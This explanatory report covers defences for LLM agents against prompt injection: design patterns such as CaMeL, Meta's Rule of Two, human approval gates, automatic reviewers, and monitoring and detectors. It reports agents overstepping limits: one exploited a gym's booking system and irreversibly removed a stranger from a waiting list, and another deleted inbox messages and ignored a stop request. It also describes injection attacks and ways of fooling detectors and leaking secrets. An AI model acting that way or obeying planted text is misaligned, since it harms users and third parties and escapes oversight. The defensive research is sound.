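A task-limited token restricts what an agent may do, but the model still chooses among the permitted actions after reading a stranger's text. A company can also rearrange the work so that the model chooses its actions before reading the text, or so that only a model without tools reads it. The designer assumes that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and uses ordinary code to limit what the model's output can trigger.

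Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that damages the system or its surroundings. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, so they describe six design patterns for restricted agents that can still do useful work.

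### Six patterns and what each gives up

In the action-selector pattern, the model responds to a request by choosing from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order. It never sees the result of the action, so text planted in the company's data can't affect it. But the model can't help with a request the developers didn't foresee, or with anything that requires it to read a document.

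In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text, and the software refuses any call that isn't on the list. If an employee asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can change the email's contents, but it can't make the assistant email anyone else. The pattern doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on a document's contents. A short plan can also be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that can only find and move files, but planted text could still get it to put sensitive files on a public network drive.

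The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that can't do anything harmful and can answer only with something like a number or a yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model that sees only these answers, then combines them. Suppose an agent has to find the month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, which its author could have achieved by sending a real invoice, but it can't make the agent look for other files. The pattern can't be used for work in which one model must read several documents together, such as explaining why two contracts conflict.

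Willison's dual-LLM pattern is more general. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents, much like a placeholder in a parameterised SQL query. But the privileged model can't react to anything surprising in the text, and the quarantined model can still put false information in the variable.

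Code-then-execute extends this by having the planner write a complete program, with branches and loops. The last pattern, context minimisation, deals with hostile users. If a customer asks a chatbot for the price of a car and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the model first turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. This removes the instruction, but also any details that the reply could have addressed.

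### How CaMeL checks each value

The best-known example of code-then-execute is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL repairs a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Under that pattern, an attacker who can edit the notes can't change the plan, but can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

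CaMeL therefore protects the values as well as the plan. Suppose a clerk at the invented company asks it to pay the invoice in supplier 214's latest email.

1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language, which might look like this:

```
invoice = get_latest_attachment(supplier=214)
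bill = quarantined_model(invoice, fields=["amount", "account"])
schedule_payment(supplier=214, amount=bill.amount, account=bill.account)
```

2. A special interpreter runs the program. It labels the invoice with its source, which is the supplier's email, and with the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model extracts the two fields in the required format.
4. The interpreter gives both fields the invoice's labels, because they came from the invoice.
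5. Before scheduling the payment, the interpreter checks the company's policy for that tool. If the policy accepts only account numbers from the supplier's record, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks a person, however persuasive the email was.

In this example, the planner mistakenly took the account number from the invoice, and the policy caught the error. But the amount is also labeled untrusted, so a policy that accepted only trusted values would block every invoice. The company would have to write a more precise rule, such as allowing an untrusted amount if it doesn't exceed the order.

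This technique is called information-flow control, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the general rule for a value z that software computes from x and y:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ is a value's label and ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. Trusted and untrusted data together make untrusted data. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

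### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that outside text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one. Policies then restrict the values that go into each tool. The guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, that every source is labelled correctly, and that the policies are correct. It doesn't cover whether a permitted value is true.

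The guarantee also depends on the program the planner writes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026) turned off CaMeL's policies and asked it to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any tool, and some attacks succeeded.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. Suppose a variable starts as "true" with a public label, and the program changes it to "false" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line and the interpreter leaves the public label in place. The variable now reveals that the balance is high, but the interpreter lets the program email it to anyone. Secrets can also leak through the software that reruns a failed program. Each run can reveal one bit of a secret through whether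 a policy blocked it, and an attacker who can cause enough reruns can recover the whole secret.

### How much work the restrictions prevent

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a coordinating agent delegates to four specialists. Using CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had configured no policies, so the drop came from fixing the plan in advance. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered too late that it needed another step. In some, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the coordinating program continued without detecting the substitution. An accounts agent could make the same mistake with a supplier's monthly statements.

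Policies can have even greater drawbacks. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL three times on each of 16 simulated banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori.

| Agent | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, policies on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are around 20 points or more, so Randori is roughly equal to CaMeL without policies. The drop with CaMeL's policies on is less likely to be due to chance, because it was large with both models.

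Randori does better partly because it tests its program on simulated data and fixes errors before running it on real data. Its planner can also "endorse" certain outside data, which means deciding in advance to treat it as trusted. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, to prove that untrusted data can't affect trusted results unless the program contains an endorsement, though it may affect whether the program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent.

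Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the task was to read a file and pay whoever it named, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. Without endorsement, the software blocks this attack but also the genuine payment. The basic design, which separates planning from reading, also accounts for much of the high score. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that a program for that task would never contain, so this separation was generally enough.

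Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons undervalue information-flow control. An agent without it needs a person to approve every consequential action, yet researchers usually count the tasks it completes without counting the approvals. Kolluri and colleagues counted only the tasks completed with no approvals. On a benchmark of office tasks, using the small model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% this way, and FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), completed 50.1%. FIDES hides outside text from the planner in variables. The planner can open a variable, but the software then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted.

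Their own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It adds a description of the policies to the planner's prompt, so the planner can avoid opening a variable just before an action that requires trusted input. It can also ask a person to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but a mistaken endorsement would release all ten jobs.

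*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that tracking labels can also slow an agent considerably. The delay matters for a chatbot, but it makes little difference when processing an invoice due in 30 days.

### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarised the result, and another agent sent messages. The user wanted a summary sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

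The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted text, into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and wrote a program that also sent the email. AppOmni's ServiceNow attack depended on a similar handover.

The fix is to give agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't read. The instructions may not depend on anything a tool returned. In 949 simulated attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the two channels. Adding the channels lowered task completion on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the zero is less informative than the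 reason for it, which is that the planted text no longer reaches a planner.

An attacker may not need to plant instructions. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, made agents leak private data through ordinary requests. In one attack, they gave the agent a mix of real and fake records and asked it to clean up the list, and the entries it refused to delete were the real ones. A dishonest supplier could send the invented company a list of guesses at a competitor's prices and ask the agent to remove the errors.

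The FlowSeal defence labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent has recognised a privacy problem. Across eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of the private items leaked. Agents completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best competing defence. FlowSeal isn't fully deterministic, because a separate model still judges whether a proposed message reveals a protected record.

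### Meta's Rule of Two

Few companies will build an interpreter that tracks labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomes the rule because property C also covers harmful changes, while his lethal trifecta covers only data theft. The original accounts-payable agent has all three properties, so the rule correctly requires supervision for it.

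But two properties can be enough for fraud. Suppose the invented company builds an agent that answers general enquiries. It reads any email and replies from the company's address, but has no access to private records, so it has only A and C. An attacker tells it to email one of the company's customers, at an address the attacker supplies, and give new bank details for future payments. The customer receives a fraudulent notice from the company's genuine address. If the right to send mail in the company's name counted as access to a sensitive system, this agent would have all three properties, but so would almost any useful business agent that takes outside input.

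An agent with A and B can cause a similar loss through a clerk. Suppose it reads invoices and supplier records but can only give advice, and hidden text in a PDF makes it report that the supplier has already confirmed a new bank account by phone. Meta says the rule doesn't cover lower-consequence results such as misinformation in an agent's answer, but in accounts payable that misinformation could lead the clerk to send a payment to the wrong account.

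Because the rule applies only within one session, it also allows two agents to have all three properties between them, as long as each has only two. One agent could read the supplier form and save a note, and a second agent with access to payments could later read it. Meta advises filtering data by author for an agent with B and C, so the rule still depends on tracking where text came from, in this case on a record that an outsider supplied the note.

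### The accounts-payable workflow, redesigned

CaMeL's planner writes a new program for each request. Nearly every invoice needs the same steps, so the invented company can have a programmer write them once and a colleague review them.

1. Code matches the sender's address to a supplier record. Email from an unknown address goes to a clerk.
2. A model with no tools reads the attached invoice and returns an order number, an invoice number and an amount. Code rejects anything in the wrong format.
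3. Code checks that the order belongs to that supplier, that the company hasn't already paid the invoice, and that the amount is within a limit.
4. Code schedules the payment to the account on file.
5. If the email asks a question, a separate model call chooses one of ten fixed replies. Code fills in the details and sends the reply to the address on the supplier's record.
6. A clerk handles whatever fails a check and everything that arrives through the supplier form. To change bank details, the clerk phones the number already on file.

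An email can't change bank details because the model has no field in which to return an account number, and the code has no step that would use one. The limit on each payment is

min(O, D) − P,

where O is the value of the order, D is the value of the goods the warehouse has recorded as delivered, and P is what the company has already paid. If the order is for $10,000 and goods worth $4,000 have arrived, hidden text that raises a first bill from $4,000 to $10,000 fails the check.

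Four of the original 24 paths from outside text to an action remain.

| Remaining path | What an attacker can influence | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Email to reading supplier records | Which supplier the code looks up, by forging the sender's address | The code opens the wrong record but sends the attacker nothing |
| Email to sending email | Which fixed reply the model chooses | A misleading reply to the real supplier |
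| Attachment to reading supplier records | Which order the code looks up | The code checks the wrong order from the same supplier |
| Attachment to scheduling a payment | The order number, invoice number and amount | An early or excessive payment to the supplier's usual account |

The supplier form and web pages no longer lead to any automated action, because only clerks read them. No outside text can trigger a search of the shared files. Stored text gives attackers no additional route either, because neither model reads the company's records.

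The remaining risk is mostly false data in permitted fields. As with the original script, this mainly helps a dishonest supplier, who could bill $4,000 for delivered goods after agreeing to a discount and still pass every check. The supplier could also put the higher amount in hidden text and show the correct amount on the page. The company could reduce this risk by having a second model read an image of the page and sending any disagreement to a clerk. The attack that defeated Randori wouldn't work, because the document can't name the payee.

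The design depends on accurate records. An employee who recorded a false delivery could raise the payment limit, and a fraudster could still try to deceive the clerk who handles bank changes.

### Is it still worth using an agent?

The redesigned workflow is hardly an agent, since the model no longer chooses the steps. The company wanted an agent to handle exceptions, but under the new design a clerk handles them again. If 85% of the 2,000 monthly invoices pass every check, the clerk has 300 left to handle. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, that work takes 25 hours and costs $1,000 a month. An unrestricted agent that handled them all perfectly would save that amount, but one diverted payment of $50,000 every 50 months would cancel the saving.

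These figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends on the value of the exceptions and the size of the possible loss. The company can also recover part of the saving. When an invoice has no order number, code could give the model a list of that supplier's open orders and let it choose one. The choice would go through the same checks, so the worst result wouldn't change. If this settled 200 of the 300 exceptions, the clerk's work would fall to a little over eight hours.

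The objection is stronger for open-ended work, where an agent is valuable largely because it can change course when it reads something unexpected. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a file assistant limited to fixed commands mostly loses its ability to search by meaning. Meta concedes that its rule doesn't fit some uses people want, such as background processes in which approvals would be disruptive or ineffective.

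A fixed script is enough when the steps are always the same and the data arrives in a standard format. If all the invented company's suppliers sent structured electronic invoices, it wouldn't need a model even to extract the fields. Varied layouts justify an extraction model, but not an agent. A planner like CaMeL's becomes useful when trusted employees make varied requests, such as for a list of last quarter's late payments to suppliers. An agent that reads outside text and then chooses its next step is best kept to work that the company can discard or undo, such as drafting a reply to a supplier's complaint.

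## When does human approval stop a harmful action?

The redesigned accounts-payable workflow still sends a clerk the cases that ordinary code can't settle, and in those cases the clerk is the last protection before payment. An approval gate is a point where a workflow stops until a person permits the next action. It prevents harm only if the harmful action reaches the gate and the person notices that something is wrong.

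### Where to put the gate

| Form of approval | Example at the invented company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | A clerk approves each payment, email and record change | The clerk stops reading closely |
| Before listed actions | A clerk approves every change of bank details | Harm can come through an action that isn't on the list |
| Above a threshold | A clerk approves payments over $10,000 | An attacker can bill just under it |
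| By two people | A clerk and the finance manager both approve a large payment | The second person may rely on the first |
| Afterwards, with the power to undo | A clerk checks the day's record changes each afternoon | Nobody can undo some actions |

Approving everything takes the most time. If a clerk spent two minutes on each of the invented company's 2,000 monthly invoices, the work would take

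2,000 × 2 minutes = 4,000 minutes ≈ 67 hours

a month, or about two-fifths of a full-time job. Suppose the company instead gates only invoices with new bank details or unusual amounts, and these make up 3% of the total. That leaves 60 cases, and the clerk can give each one ten minutes:

60 × 10 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours.

The clerk spends 85% less time overall, but five times as long on each risky case. The average is ten minutes, with 15 minutes for each of the ten monthly changes of bank details and nine for each of the 50 unusual amounts. Nobody looks at the other 1,940 invoices, so the code's checks against orders and deliveries have to be good enough on their own.

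More approval requests can also make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, a tired reviewer is likely to keep clicking "approve", so a malicious request late in the queue gets through. These results come from simulated reviewers, not real people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has similarly argued to NIST that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

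Organisations usually require human approval for payments, changes to bank details, deletions, messages to outsiders and new permissions. A new permission does no harm by itself, but an agent could later use it for actions that don't need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend approval for system resets, and advise organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They suggest sorting actions by likely damage, probability and reversibility.

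The agencies also say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An instruction to "ask before changing bank details" is just more text in the model's prompt, so an attacker who can persuade the model to make the change may also be able to persuade it not to ask. Such instructions can also fail without an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

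Code can enforce the approval rule regardless of what the model writes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. An action that nobody anticipated therefore goes to a person.

The code that decides whether a payment needs human approval should check the supplier's past invoices to see if the amount is unusual, rather than rely on the model's description. It should also add up recent payments to the same supplier. Otherwise, with a $10,000 threshold, two payments of $9,000 would go through without approval.

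### How carefully people review

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names automation bias and decision fatigue as two reasons why reviewers miss things. Reviewers with automation bias tend to trust automated output too much and stop forming an independent view. Decision fatigue makes them less careful as they answer one request after another.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they want the work done another way.

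Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

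The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a clerk handling an employer's money. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make automatic approval the default. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

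Adding a second approver would not fix a rate that low. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests independently, together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%.

Two approvers would catch fewer harmful actions if the second trusted the first. Two-person approval is more useful against a dishonest employee, who would then need an accomplice.

Records of real work show a similar trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is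 the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the AI's code improved, in which case fewer comments would be reasonable.

Some users get so tired of approval requests that they turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

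Yan found that people mostly put off decisions they could have made in advance. In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, while a second group, who decided only on actions that a model referred to them, blocked 53.9%.

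Every participant in a third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions. Overall, they blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or 40%.

In the second group, the model had flagged all seven actions, but people still approved 46% of them, so detection alone did not reliably stop questionable actions. However, Yan measured overreach against the assigned task, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. The experiment also involved no attacker. For actions that should never be allowed, such as an invoice agent deleting audit logs, the experiment suggests that a fixed prohibition is safer for a company than human approval.

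### What the approver needs to see

An approver can judge only what is on the screen, and an attacker may influence part of it. If the agent explains its own request, it may repeat a false claim from an attacker's email. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and technical experts were often easier to deceive. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check.

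Approvers are better able to stop a harmful action when they have better information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. To see the problem, the approver has to know what the user forbade and how the agent made the file.

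Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Genuine requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
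| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts in any form. Replacing the log with an organised summary may have made no further difference, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests and refused one genuine request in seven. At that refusal rate, the invented company's clerk would wrongly hold up eight or nine of the 60 monthly cases.

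Real approvers would probably do worse at spotting harmful requests, because such requests are much rarer at work. People caught at least 45% of harmful requests when half of all requests were harmful, but only 13.6% in Anthropic's test, where each session had one. The tasks also differed, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

In accounts payable, code should build the approval screen from the company's own records. For a change of bank details, the screen could show the old and new account numbers, recent payments to the supplier, and when the supplier's phone number last changed. The screen should mark anything written by the supplier or the agent as unverified. The approval should cover only the exact change shown, so a different account number would need a new approval.

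The clerk still has to confirm the change through a separate channel, by calling the supplier at the number on file. A busy clerk may skip the call and click "approve". The company could prevent this by hiding the new account number, making the clerk type in the number the supplier reads out, and having code compare the two. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this kind of deliberate friction to keep reviewers engaged. The paper also recommends flagging low-quality approvals and not letting people approve actions that benefit them. At the invented company, the employee who ordered the goods should therefore not approve an unusual payment for them. A manager could also occasionally place a fake request in the queue to measure how often the clerk catches one.

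### When nobody can undo the action

Reviewing actions afterwards saves time because work doesn't have to wait for a clerk, but it is a safeguard only if someone can reverse the action. In a case from August 2026, an agent made a change that it couldn't reverse. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man's AI assistant found a flaw in a gym's booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When the man then asked it to move him up a waiting list, the assistant found that the system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

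*An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) identifies the assistant as an OpenClaw agent. According to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the man had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The agent did what its user asked in an unacceptable way, by exploiting the gym's software. Nobody had attacked the agent or planted instructions for it.

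An approval prompt might not have prevented this. If the agent had asked the man for permission to "update waiting list position", he would probably have agreed, since that was his request. The prompt would have had to show that another customer would lose their place. The gym could have prevented the harm more reliably by having its system reject any cancellation that didn't come from the person who made the booking.

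The invented company should therefore check how it would reverse each action before it relies on later review.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | When a person should review it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment | Yes, by deleting the draft | Any time before someone sends it |
| Change bank details | Yes, until a payment uses them | Before the change takes effect |
| Send a payment | Only if a bank or the recipient cooperates | Before |
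| Delete a supplier record | Only if a backup exists | Before |
| Email a contract to an outsider | No | Before |

A delay can make more actions reversible. If new bank details took effect only after five working days, and code immediately notified the supplier at its old contact address, the real supplier would have time to object. In the injected-invoice example, the false account number was on the record for two weeks before a payment used it. A clerk who phoned suppliers about each day's changes would have caught it in time, but not if the real invoice had arrived the same morning as the change.

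### Approval by a second model

A second AI model can review actions faster than a person and doesn't get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. A quick first check passes most actions, and the model reasons at length only about those it flags. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

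Anthropic found that this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than the reviewer alone.

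Automatic reviewers do much worse when an action is harmful only because the agent lacks authority for it. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority, and using stronger models didn't consistently help. The samples were small, with only 24 such actions for Claude Code.

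Missing information explains most of these errors. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, neither the user's request nor the tools' output contained the rule the action broke. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating which items the agent could change, the share of unauthorised actions that got through fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. An experienced employee might have known the unwritten rule, but the study did not test people.

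An email starts the invented company's agent, so there is no user request for a second model to check the agent's actions against. The company would instead have to write down what the agent may do, such as paying open orders to accounts on file. Ordinary code can enforce a rule that precise more reliably than a model can. A second model is more useful for judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a drafted reply to one supplier reveals another's prices.

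Attackers can also target the reviewing model, as Rehberger's successful attacks on Anthropic's coding tool showed. An attack that works on one customer's reviewing model may work on every customer's, whereas clerks at different companies don't all make the same mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person approve them as well when the stakes are high. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

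## What can monitoring detect, and what must follow an alert?

If an attack succeeds through one of the 1,940 monthly invoices that no clerk reviews, the invented company will find out only from its own records or from a supplier that has not been paid.

### What a useful record contains

David C advises organisations to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, which may mean logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording which tool the agent chose for each call, the arguments, the result, and what later used that result. Suppose the company still runs its original accounts-payable agent, which can change bank details. The record of one run might contain these entries.

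| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Email 8841 arrived on 3 March at 10:41 |
| Text the model read, and its source | All the text extracted from the PDF attached to email 8841 |
| Tool call and arguments | Change bank details: supplier 214, new account ending 7730 |
| Result | Accepted at 10:42 |
| Identity | Accounts-payable agent, run 5127 |
| Approval | None |

Two weeks later, supplier 214 complains about a missing payment. An investigator can trace it to one email:

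1. The payment went to the account ending 7730, which the agent had read from the supplier's record.
2. The history of that record shows that run 5127 entered the number on 3 March.
3. Among everything the model read in run 5127, the number appears only in the PDF attached to email 8841.
4. A search for the same number or sender in other runs shows whether the attacker tried again.

The third step works only if the company kept the text the model received, since a saved image of the invoice wouldn't show hidden words. Even then, the match shows where the number came from but doesn't prove that the PDF's wording caused the model's output.

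An agent can also cite its sources, but an investigator needs to know which documents the citations refer to. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from simulated banking agents that cited documents by labels such as "in-3". Two LLMs were asked to reconstruct where certain values had come from. When the log lacked the table linking labels to documents, Anthropic's Sonnet still found every earlier document containing the value. But in 26 of the 28 cases that required the table, it made claims about the agent's citations that the log didn't support. The claims were correct in 22 of those 26 cases, which would make the guessing hard to notice.

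A shared service account breaks the trace at the second step. If three agents use one account, the accounting program records only that this account changed supplier 214's bank details at 10:42. The investigator then has to compare times across the three agents' logs, and could identify the wrong run if their clocks differ by a few seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the same failure in agents that serve several people without recording whose task they are doing.

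When agents delegate tasks, separate accounts are not enough to trace an action to whoever started it. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), the log records one agent's request to an outside service but not that another agent started the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. A complete record of the delegation chain would still identify only whose authority an agent used. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that an injected action belongs to the same chain as the genuine task, so the chain does not show whether anyone in it wanted the action.

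### What detectors look for and what they miss

Data-loss prevention inspects outgoing data, whereas the methods below look for signs of an attack in what the agent does.

The simplest form of monitoring is a fixed rule about the agent's actions. The company could raise an alert whenever two suppliers' records contain the same account number, or whenever a run that began with an invoice changes bank details. Such rules are inexpensive and easy to explain, but they miss any attack that nobody thought to write a rule for. If updating bank details is part of the agent's job, they also can't distinguish a change prompted by instructions injected into an invoice from a genuine one, because both use a permitted tool in the normal order.

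Behavioural detectors learn what normal runs look like and flag departures from them. *DriftNet* (2026) reports a detector that made 26 errors on 1,722 simulated runs. Twelve of those errors were missed attacks, and in 11 of them, one or two bad steps were hidden in an otherwise normal run. An agent that handles an invoice correctly except for one wrong account number would produce a similar run.

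Behaviour can also be a poor guide because the attacker controls part of it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that some of their detectors relied heavily on the length of tool results. When they added 1,200 characters to each planted text, one detector's catch rate fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer texts would still have deceived an agent. New tools can also cause false alarms. When they hid all tool names from a detector that read sequences of tool calls, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Including unknown tools in its training largely prevented this.

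Repeated failed tool calls can also be a sign of an attack. David C writes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so these failures could reveal one early. This works much better when the agent has narrow permissions. With the token for one invoice described earlier, a request to change bank details fails and can raise an alert, but under the original broad account the same request succeeds, so there is no failure to detect. An attacker who has perfected the wording elsewhere may not cause any failures either.

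The company could also plant decoys, such as a fake supplier record or password that no genuine task needs. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for the chance of catching a thief who takes one item at random:

k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where k is the number of decoys, m is the number of real items, and β is the chance that the detector misses a stolen decoy. If the company added eight fake suppliers to its 800 real ones, a thief who took one record would touch a decoy only about 1% of the time. A thief who took 100 would touch at least one about 65% of the time. An attacker who redirects payments for a supplier they can already name would never touch one.

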